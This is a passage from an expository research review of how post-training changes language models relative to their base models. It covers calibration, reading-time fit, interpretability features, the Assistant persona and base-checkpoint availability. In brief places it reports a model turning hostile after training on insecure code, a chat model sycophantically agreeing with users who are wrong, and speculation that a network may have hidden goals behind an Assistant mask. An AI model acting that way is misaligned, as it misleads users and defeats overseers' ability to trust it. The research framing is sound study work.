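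Their results for surprisal alone are more favourable to the tuned models. The tuned version fitted reading times better in 8 of 14 comparisons, including 4 of the 6 for LLaMA-2. Tuned LLaMA-2 did worse mostly when they replaced surprisal with entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty before the next word appears. The two GPT-3.5 models did worse in all 4 of their comparisons, but the base model used was davinci-002, whereas the GPT-3.5 models probably came from code-davinci-002.

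Base models that predict text better tend to fit human reading times worse, perhaps because they anticipate words that would surprise a person. On the eye-tracking data, the fit scores were 15.2 for the smallest GPT-2 and 8.2 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Tuning usually made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, so the base-model trend suggests they should fit reading times better. The paper's stronger finding is that in 32 of 34 cases, the tuned models fit reading times less well than this trend predicts.

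Later research supports using surprisal but also shows its limits. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages, and *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) finds the same in three collections of Chinese reading data. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) concludes that larger and more powerful models are worse at capturing how word probability affects reading.

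*Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) compared models' surprisal with people's ratings of how novel a metaphor is. Instruction tuning mostly weakened this relationship, though it strengthened the relationship for Llama in some datasets. A base model, often a small one, is therefore the safer choice for research on human readers.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Researchers also use a model's probabilities to measure its confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, the answers it gives 80% probability are right 80% of the time. To measure calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If half of a model's answers have 80% confidence and 60% accuracy, and the other half have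 no gap, the error is 0.10.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report is the usual historical reference for how post-training affects calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. This kind of before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of the chat format.

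*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated them by testing chat models with and without their templates. The tests used six pairs of open-weight models and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table shows the calibration error of the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters.

| Model | Base | Chat model, no template | Chat model, with template |
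|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Changing the weights raised the error from 0.06 to 0.19 on average, and adding the template raised it to 0.22, while accuracy rose by about 5 points overall. Most of the increase in error therefore comes from training, although the size of the increase varies greatly between models.

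The template also affects a model's confidence in an answer by presenting the answer as the model's own or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in the assistant's turn or the user's, then had the model judge whether it was correct. Confidence was on average 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how they measured it, when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference between base and chat models when the models wrote their own answers to trivia questions instead of answering multiple-choice ones. Confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer. In OLMo 2, the calibration error was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When the base model scored the final model's answers, the error was only 0.027, so most of the increase had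 appeared by the end of SFT.

A base model is not well calibrated on every kind of question. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, OLMo 2's base model had a calibration error of 0.230 when it scored the chat model's answers. This was still about half the chat model's own error of 0.440.

Much of the overconfidence is easy to correct. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusts a chat model's confidence to match a base model's on questions where both choose the same answer. With Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the base model, this reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. The method changes only one number, a temperature. Raising the temperature had not restored text-davinci-002's lost variety, so overconfidence on multiple-choice questions seems to be a simpler distortion than mode collapse. (Tan and colleagues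 could also recover much of the base model's calibration from the chat model's internal activity.)

### What a chat model's probability measures

Pretraining trains a model to match frequencies. If 70% of the documents that begin a certain way continue with "heads", the model predicts them best by giving "heads" a probability of 0.7. SFT trains it to match the frequencies in the demonstrations instead, and the later stages favour whatever earns more reward. The model's probabilities then measure how likely the assistant is to say a text, rather than estimating how likely that text is in the world.

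This change can make a model overconfident even when training works as intended. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the questions in a large group, and answer A is right for 80% of them and answer B for the other 20%. A calibrated base model gives A a probability of 0.8. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best solution multiplies the 4:1 odds by e⁶, or about 400, so the trained model gives A a probability of 99.9%.

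The trained model is also right more often, almost 80% of the time, compared with 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) when sampling from the base model. Training causes both the higher accuracy and the overconfidence by shifting probability toward A.

Wagner and Abend therefore consider it a category error to call this a calibration failure. In their view, a model whose task is to answer correctly should put all its probability on its best guess, and a user who wants to know how likely that guess is to be right should ask the model. This explains well why token probabilities become too high, but it doesn't apply to the percentages that chat models state when asked. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also had the models state a percentage for each of the four options in every question. The average calibration error was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for chat models in their template. These errors are calibration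 failures, because a stated percentage is supposed to match the chance of being right. Wagner and Abend accept that current models often state probabilities badly.

A base model's probabilities don't directly estimate the truth either, because people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Base models may do well on exam questions because the answers printed beside such questions are usually correct, so the likely answer is usually the right one.

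The difference between likely text and a good reply also appears when models predict people's decisions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, gave 120 pairs of base and chat models the record of a game up to the point where a person had to make a decision, such as whether to accept an offer. In games with several rounds, the probabilities the base model gave to each choice correlated better with people's decisions than the chat model's did in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Base models still won about five times as often as chat models when both received plain text and when both received the chat template, so the format doesn't explain their advantage.

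The chat models did better at predicting one-off games, by about four to one, and choices between simple lotteries, by about two to one. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes predictions toward what people ought to do by the standards of game theory or social approval. This improves predictions when people behave that way, but not once they start to retaliate or return favours. The explanation fits the pattern well, but the comparison doesn't show which stage of post-training is responsible.

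### Matching the measure to the question

These differences determine which model to use and whether to measure or ask.

| Question | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Did pretraining teach a grammatical rule or a fact about the world? | Log-probabilities of minimal pairs under the base model | The sentences may also differ in word frequency or length |
| How predictable is a word to a human reader? | Surprisal from a base model, often a small one | A large model may predict better than people do |
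| What will the assistant say? | The chat model's token probabilities, with its template and system prompt | They are not estimates of what is true or common |
| Can the assistant recognise a good sentence or a correct answer? | A direct question, in several wordings | A failure may come from the wording |
| How likely is an answer to be right? | The base model's probability for it, or a stated percentage, checked against questions with known answers | Calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another |

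None of these measures can directly show how often a base model would tell a fairy tale. A fairy tale and a detective story differ in nearly every word, so they don't form a minimal pair. If one story has a log-probability of −900 and the other −950, the gap may only mean that the second story is longer or has a few unusual names. Even a fair comparison of two stories would not give each genre's share, which is the total probability of every possible story in that genre. Researchers have to estimate it by sampling.

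Probabilities can answer a narrower version of the question. A researcher could give the base and chat models the same neutral story openings and read the probability of "Once upon a time" as the next words. This would show how much post-training had changed the probability of one common fairy-tale phrase, even if the phrase were too rare to turn up in samples. But it would miss fairy tales that begin in other ways, and leaving out the chat template could distort the chat model's figure, as bare sentences seem to have done for Gemma. The researcher should therefore also measure the chat model inside its template, after a request for a story.

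## What changes inside the network

Post-training changes a network's output probabilities, but it could do so in very different ways. It might build new mechanisms for acting as an assistant, or it might leave most of the network unchanged and alter which existing abilities the model uses by default. The second case would be better for a researcher who has only the chat model, because much of what they find in it would also be true of the base model.

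### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues make a detailed case for selection with their persona selection model. They argue that during pretraining, a network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting text often means working out what a particular person would say or do. They also argue that post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, and that people who use a chatbot mostly interact with that character.

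They say the idea is not new and credit half a dozen earlier writers. One is Janus, who also described text-davinci-002's favourite numbers. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, Janus argued that a base model is better thought of as a simulator of characters than as a character. Another is the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who pointed out in 2025 that the Assistant was barely defined at first. When Askell and colleagues wrote their fourteen conversations, they were asking a base model to play a kind of character its training text had barely described.

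Some of the evidence comes from how training generalises. Researchers have found that a model trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests may also start to express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen if the training prompts ask for insecure code, even though the answers are essentially the same. The persona model explains the difference by what each answer implies about the character giving it, since adding security holes unasked suggests malice and adding them on request does not.

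Part of this may simply be that a habit appears mostly under the kind of prompt it was trained with. Zhao and colleagues found that a goblin habit trained under a distinctive prompt mostly showed up with that prompt, and a model trained to write insecure code on request might likewise write it mostly when asked. But that would not explain why training on unrequested insecure code led to hostility instead of just more insecure code.

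Other evidence comes from odd behaviour. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why post-training would have rewarded this, but a human character in a story might well say it.

The most useful observations for research on base models are of what chat models write outside a conversation. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat template, it continued them as part of a data file from a programming notebook. They report that, without the template, chat models usually behave much like base models.

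Leaving out the chat template does not turn a chat model back into its base model. In one test, a user promises to flip a coin and, depending on the result, assign either a harmless probability problem or a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The text stops just before the result, while it is still the user's turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave each outcome about half the probability.

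Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network only simulates characters, and any goals belong to those characters. At the other, the network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged, even if no single character has that aim. They don't think current evidence settles the question.

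Evidence that old parts of the network survive is also not enough to support the persona model. A short round of training on almost anything would probably leave most of a network close to where it started, whether or not the training had selected a character. Whether the base model's internals survive is therefore a separate question, which researchers can test more directly.

### Features that carry over

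At every layer, a network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. In Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, the list has 1,152 numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to one concept, so researchers train a second, much simpler network to rewrite the activation as a sum:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at this token. The second network is called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its dictionary may contain tens or hundreds of thousands of features, but training pushes it to use only a few for any one token. For the word "lighthouse", the active features might include one for coasts and one for old buildings. Researchers name the features by looking at the text that activates them most, but this doesn't always work. In *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama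 3.1 8B, people couldn't interpret about 10% of the features they checked.

In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether an SAE trained on one version of a model works on the other. They replaced the activations at a middle layer of Mistral-7B with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model then predicted ordinary text. The table shows the increase in loss, the average negative log-probability per token.

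| Dictionary learned on | Used in the base model | Used in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Chat model | 0.28 | 0.08 |

A loss increase of 0.10 means the actual next token typically gets about 10% less probability. In the chat model, the base model's dictionary did almost as well as the chat model's own. For comparison, replacing the activations with zeros raised the chat model's loss by more than 8.

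The chat model's dictionary worked less well in the base model, where it more than doubled the loss increase. This matters to anyone who can only study a chat model but wants to draw conclusions about its base model. But in the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat dictionary did nearly as well in the base model as the base model's own dictionary.

Kissane and colleagues also report two failures. The dictionaries did very badly on unusually large activations, mostly at line breaks and the marker that begins a text. These were less than 1% of all activations and are excluded from the figures above. Further training on 5 million tokens fixed the problem in Mistral, whereas training an SAE from scratch takes 800 million. In Gemma v1 2B, the dictionaries did not transfer at all. Its weights differed more than usual between the base and chat versions.

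Later work mostly confirms that features transfer. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that base dictionaries did almost as well on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B as dictionaries trained on that version. In *Llama Scope*, base dictionaries transferred at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B except the last. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same exception in Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a base dictionary explained only half the variation in a Qwen3 chat model's activations at the last block, but intervening on some of its features there still changed the outcome in all 30 cases tested.

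The network settles on its next token in the last layers, so it makes sense that training on answers would change them most. This agrees with the view in *Represented but misread* that post-training mainly changes how a network reads out what it represents.

The active features can change even when transfer is good. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares the activations of Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning on single tasks. After 2,000 examples of one reasoning task, activations at a late layer still pointed in nearly the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 (identical directions score 1). But the similarity of the feature strengths at that layer had fallen to 0.56, compared with 0.87 at an early layer.

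These SAEs set a feature to zero when it falls below a threshold, so a small shift in an activation can switch several features on or off. A dictionary can therefore still describe a network accurately after training has changed which features are active. However, Chopra started from Gemma's chat version, so the experiment shows what narrow fine-tuning does to a finished assistant. Turning a base model into an assistant may have different effects.

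### Features found only in the chat model

An SAE trained on a base model can't easily reveal a concept that only the chat model has, because the SAE's dictionary has no entry for that concept. Researchers therefore use a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a single strength for a given piece of text but two directions, one for each model. If the base model's direction shrinks to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

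*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that features that appear to exist only in the chat model are often present in the base model too. It compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer using a crosscoder, which learns a direction for each feature in each model. The usual training method penalises the length of every direction, so a concept that is only weakly present in the base model can end up with no direction there. The base model may also represent the concept through a combination of other features. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 apparently chat-only features, but most of them had at least one of these two problems.

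A different method, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, wrongly identified far fewer features as chat-only. Many of the chat-only features it found were easy to interpret. Several responded to different kinds of requests that the model refuses, and others to false statements by the user or to the requested length of the answer. One was strongly active for the question "When were you scared?" and much less so for "When are people scared?". About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's markers.

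These features also affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added a set of chat-only features, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. They measured how far the output probabilities were from the unmodified chat model's. Over the first nine tokens of a response, adding the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. Copying the chat model's activations only at the template markers closed about as much of the gap as adding the more chat-specific half.

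Marks and colleagues note that chat-only features made up less than 1% of the dictionary in this study, but that percentage is a poor guide to how much is new in the chat model. A few features can have a large effect on behaviour, as the experiment shows, and the count leaves out anything the crosscoder missed. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as the part it reconstructed.

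Crosscoders can also miss things known to be there. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several versions on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a particular behaviour. The improved crosscoders found a feature responsible for the behaviour in only four or five of the ten models, depending on their settings. A version designed to look for differences found one in all ten. These models had narrow training, so the rates may not apply to an ordinary chat model, but a crosscoder's failure to find much new in a model is weak evidence that little has changed.

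Even a genuine chat-only feature may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a feature learned during chat training from an existing one that has started to respond to different text. For example, a feature for false statements by the user could be new, or it could be an old feature for errors that now responds to the user's turn.

### The Assistant Axis

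In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant character inside three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the model's activations over its answers to get a vector for each role, and made another vector for the model's ordinary behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the vector for ordinary behaviour minus the average of the role vectors.

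This direction closely matched the main way the roles differed. Consultants and reviewers were near the Assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were near the other. When the researchers prompted Qwen to be an economist and pushed its activations away from the Assistant's end, its reply gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Without the push, its reply had named Alibaba as its developer.

To find out whether the axis existed before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from chat models and added it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and sampled 400 continuations at each steering strength. When they steered toward the Assistant end of the axis, the continuations described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious or spiritual purpose less often. After the opening "I would describe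 myself as", the continuations more often described someone friendly or kind.

In these base models, the direction was already related to helpful people. Its link with being an AI seems to have come later. This is good evidence against the idea that post-training created the Assistant from nothing, and it fits the persona selection model well. But the experiment doesn't show that the direction was especially important to the base models, because the researchers chose it from the chat models.

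In another test, the team ran Gemma's base model over text that the chat model had written in its various roles, and found nearly the same main differences between roles as in the chat model. Since the chat model wrote all the text, the test doesn't show which characters the base model would produce by itself, or how often.

Differences between roles also accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations when the models gave ordinary answers. Lu and colleagues think much of the rest concerns the content and grammar of the response.

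In the same study, requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved the models away from the Assistant's end of the axis. If the Assistant's character shapes a chatbot's default stories, asking for a specific voice may weaken that influence. This would help explain why a model with very repetitive default stories can still write other kinds, though the study did not measure the variety of stories.

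### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

Post-training can also change behaviour by strengthening parts that the base model already has. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, a study of why chat models agree with users who are wrong. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice science questions that it answered correctly, then added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For about a third of the questions, at least one wrong suggestion changed the model's answer.

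The researchers looked for the cause among the attention heads, the parts of a network that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran the model with and without the user's opinion. Then, in the run with the opinion, they replaced one head's output with its output from the other run. A score of 0 means the replacement had no effect on the answer, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the answer the model gave without the opinion.

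Some heads in the earlier layers carried the user's opinion, while others in later layers retrieved the answer, whether or not the user had expressed an opinion. On questions where the model had wrongly agreed with the user, replacing four of the earlier heads cut the rate of wrong agreement from 100% to 13.5%. The team then repeated the measurements on the base model. The table shows the average score of the chat model's ten strongest heads of each kind, and of the same heads in the base model.

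| Heads | Base model | Chat model | Also among the base model's ten strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the answer | 0.117 | 0.118 | 9 of 10 |
| Carry the stated opinion | 0.051 | 0.116 | 7 of 10 |

Post-training hardly changed answer retrieval but more than doubled the effect of the attention heads that carry an opinion. It evidently strengthened a mechanism the base model already had. Such a mechanism would help a base model predict text, because a document that gives an answer once is likely to repeat it.

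The doubling probably overstates the change. Chen and colleagues chose heads that were strong in the chat model, so some will have been chosen partly because they happened to score higher there than in the base model. Across all the early heads, each additional point in a head's base-model score went with 1.33 additional points in its chat-model score, which suggests a smaller increase. The chat model also received its questions inside a chat template, while the base model did not. The retrieval heads were selected in the same way and tested with the same change of format but did not get stronger, so the difference between the two groups is still convincing.

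The comparison covers one model family and can't show which stage of post-training strengthened the heads. It does show that a researcher who measured only the chat model would find the right heads but overestimate how much a stated opinion affects the base model's answers.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA* (2023), which predates most of these experiments, Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed a stronger version of the selection view called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format and style to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any preference training. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

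Lin and colleagues compared chat models with their base models token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They had a chat model write an answer, then checked how the base model ranked the chosen token at each position. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the tokens that differed were stylistic, such as transitions and safety warnings.

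These percentages are easy to overinterpret. At each position, the base model was given the chat model's answer so far. Nearly any model will predict "time" after "Once upon a", even if it wouldn't have started a fairy tale itself. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and a few of those could determine the subject of the whole answer. The differences also come early. Minder and colleagues found that the gap between Gemma's base and chat probabilities was more than three times as large in the first nine tokens as over the full response.

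Comparing token ranks also misses changes in probability. If a base model gives its top-ranked token a probability of 30% and the chat model gives the same token 99%, Lin and colleagues' test counts the position as unchanged. A chat model could therefore lose most of the base model's variety even if both models have the same most likely token at nearly every step.

Later studies question whether the changes are only superficial. Lin and colleagues had reported that a base model given three example answers and some instructions could match fine-tuned models, but *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that this method did worse than fine-tuning on an established test. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) reported in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that performance on tasks such as mathematics kept improving as they added fine-tuning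 examples, well after the models had learned the right style.

Evidence from reinforcement learning supports both sides. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from a small Qwen model and its checkpoints as it learned mathematics with verifiable rewards. Only about ten features changed much. The ones that grew stronger were mostly for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the boundaries between steps, and the changes were largest near the output.

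Adding the strengthened features to the starting model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% it reached through training. But that score required the right answer in the right format, and most of the gain was in format. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less. Training for another 2,000 steps did improve the mathematics, raising that share from 30% to 41%. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a base model first becomes an assistant.

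Du and colleagues also tested a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. They collected 29 problems that it got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model from before that training, it solved all 29 at least once. For these problems, training made existing solutions more likely. This does not show that the same is true of every ability, since small models can find some right answers by luck and longer training may go further.

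*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning adds few new features, though it keeps changing which ones matter most. With supervised fine-tuning, the features formed early and then stayed fairly stable.

Results on unfamiliar tasks are mixed too. Marks and colleagues cite a finding that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, which supports the selection view. But they also cite experiments in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch. The superficial alignment hypothesis is therefore a good approximation for style and for knowledge already widespread in the training documents, but less reliable for skills trained at length during post-training.

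### From shared features to the base model

If a dictionary learned on a base model describes what a chat model is doing, a researcher can conclude that the base model could represent those concepts. This conclusion is less secure when only the chat model is available. It is still reasonable for general concepts at a middle layer, such as dragons, because the two models seem to share most features there. It is risky for concepts related to refusals, the user's errors or the chat template, because crosscoders have found features in these areas that are specific to the chat model.

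Shared features are much weaker evidence of what the base model would write. A network turns its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities by exponentiating them, so slightly stronger activity in a few existing features could make a rare opening such as "Once" the usual one. The two models could therefore have exactly the same feature dictionary and still write completely different stories by default.

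The transfer results don't support Benzon's claim that the fairy tale is ChatGPT's prototype of a story. A fairy-tale feature present in both the base and chat models would show that the base model represents the genre, but the claim is about how readily ChatGPT produces fairy tales. A researcher could test this kind of claim in an open model by measuring how active the feature is just before a story begins, first in the base model across many neutral openings and then in the chat model after a request for a story that names no genre. Weakening the feature in the chat model would show whether the model's fairy tales depend on it.

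Marks and colleagues warn that people may find features reused from pretraining easier to interpret than features learned later. If so, the search for features is biased, and researchers will overestimate how much of the base model remains in the chat model.

They also expect chat models to become less like their base models as developers use more computation for post-training. Most published tests of transfer used models that had little post-training compared with their pretraining. A researcher who applies those results to a recent reasoning model is assuming that much longer reinforcement learning has left the same features in place, and can't check this directly without the base checkpoint.

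## Choosing and using a base model for research

Running a base model is the surest way to learn what it does. A researcher first has to find a suitable checkpoint and then prompt it in a way that allows a fair comparison with the chat model.

### Which base models are available in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer only post-trained versions of their leading models. Google does publish base versions of Gemma, its smaller open-weight family, and White and Arase tested some of them. DeepSeek publishes DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base alongside the post-trained version. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* collection (2025) includes a base model from July 2025, and the Chinese company StepFun released *Step 3.5 Flash Base* with its training code. For researchers with little hardware, the European Open Source AI Index lists small models such as SmolLM3-3B-Base, which has 3 billion parameters.

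A company may publish a model's weights without publishing its base version. Thinking Machines released the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* names several variants, none of them a base model, and at launch a Hugging Face user asked whether the company would release one. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final training phase used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Some of Inkling's habits may therefore come from Kimi, but outsiders can't check this without the base checkpoint. Meta, whose Llama base models appear in many of the experiments described earlier, has also become less open. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without any weights.

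The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the most useful models for studying post-training. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3's data, checkpoints, training code and logs. In March 2026, Ai2 announced Olmo Hybrid, which has a different architecture, and released its base, SFT and DPO versions (Ai2, 2026). Researchers can load its intermediate checkpoints by branch name from the download page, Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B*.

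### What became of OpenAI's base models

Researchers once had access to base models from OpenAI too. One was code-davinci-002, which was probably the starting point for text-davinci-002 and the first ChatGPT models. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down three days later, according to *Deprecations*, its record of retired models. Users objected, and OpenAI promised to keep supporting the model for researchers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reports. *Deprecations* also lists a second shutdown date, 4 January 2024. The recommended replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, is not a base model.

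OpenAI retired the original davinci on the same day and replaced it with davinci-002. OpenAI (2023) had already announced that it did not plan to release new models through its Completions API, which continues a text without a chat format. It scheduled davinci-002 to shut down on 28 September 2026, and by 18 November it had removed the model from its list of upcoming shutdowns. Microsoft also lists davinci-002 as retired from its own cloud service.

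Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat Janus's comparison of davinci with text-davinci-002, because OpenAI has withdrawn both models. A researcher who wants others to be able to check the work should therefore choose a model with downloadable weights and keep a copy.

### Why a recent base model may not be raw

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compares davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests contaminated the air. According to Microsoft's *Davinci-002*, the model's training data end in September 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The data therefore can't include text from ChatGPT, though they may include a little machine-written text because GPT-3 already existed. Milička and colleagues point out that nobody can rule out chatbot output in the training data of newer base models such as Llama and Mistral.

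A base model trained on recent web pages learns how chatbots tell stories as well as how people do, which matters for research on defaults. Olmo 3's pretraining data may be an example. The fiction in it already contains the name Elara, which was almost absent from the novels Hamilton and Mimno used for comparison. Chatbot stories on the web are a likely source, although amateur fiction may also favour different names from published novels.

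Developers also add machine-written text on purpose. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes a training set of 17 trillion tokens. A partner company generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for it, partly by having models rephrase existing documents. Rephrased text may keep the original's facts but take on the style of the model that rewrote it.

Base training also changes near its end, in a stage called mid-training. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* describes this stage as a phase of targeted, high-quality data. Developers often lower the learning rate during it so that each update moves the weights less, a practice called annealing. Olmo 3's base model trained on 6 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, and then longer documents, according to Karouzos and colleagues.

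Those 100 billion tokens are under 2% of the total, but they include instructions and reasoning traces. InstructGPT, an early post-trained model, used roughly 600,000 tokens of demonstrations. If only 1% of Olmo 3's mid-training data looked like instructions and answers, that would be a billion tokens, more than 1,500 times as many. Olmo 3's base model may therefore have learned a good deal about how an assistant answers before SFT begins.

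Arcee AI released *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* specifically for researchers with this concern. It is one of three versions of Trinity Large, a model with about 400 billion parameters, that Arcee AI began releasing on 27 January 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). TrueBase is a checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens into pretraining, before any annealing or instruction data. Developers typically introduce instruction data in the later phases of pretraining, according to VentureBeat. *Trinity-Large-Base* comes from the same run after 17 trillion tokens, and the third version is a lightly post-trained chat model.

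TrueBase was trained without instruction data, but probably with some machine-written text. The later phases of pretraining used 7 trillion tokens, so if the training set contained all 8 trillion synthetic tokens, at least 1 trillion must have been in the first phase, which produced TrueBase. The model is also too large for many university groups to run. Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal* is a smaller alternative with 26 billion parameters, though it too was trained on a significant amount of mathematics and code.

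The best checkpoint depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know what a network learns from human writing alone needs the least contaminated model available. For studying what post-training changed, the right comparison is the last checkpoint before post-training, even if it has seen instructions, because an earlier checkpoint would mix the effect of post-training with that of mid-training. TrueBase and Trinity-Large-Base differ by 7 trillion tokens of training as well as by instruction data, so a difference between them could have several causes.

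### Giving both models a fair prompt

A base model and a chat model normally receive different prompts, and the effect of the different prompts can look like an effect of training. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) ran into this problem with Qwen3-1.7B in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They asked the chat model twenty open-ended questions, such as what fascinates it, and its answers kept returning to the philosophy of mind. They then wanted to know whether the base model's answers did the same.

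The base model produced gibberish when prompted with the chat template because it could not interpret the template's special markers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore gave it each question as plain text, after the words "Answer the following question", and used the template only for the chat model. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the chat model's answers and fewer than 9% of the base model's. "Experience" appeared in 35% and 15%, respectively.

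These numbers are consistent with Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's suggestion that post-training amplified an existing habit. But the weights and the prompt both changed, so either could have caused the difference. The added words also resemble an exam paper, which might lead a base model to give short factual answers. They acknowledge the confound and suggest giving the base model a few worked examples in a matching format, but did not run that test.

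An even better method is to give both models identical plain text, so that only the weights differ, and then give the chat model the same request inside its template to see the effect of the format. A researcher needs both comparisons because plain text is an unusual input for a chat model, as Gemma's poor grammar scores without a template suggest.

Base and chat models can also respond differently to the same plain text. Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts to continue. Base models did so, but chat models tended to treat the passage as a task, answering questions in it or summarising it. The team had to add a system prompt instructing the chat models to continue in the same style.

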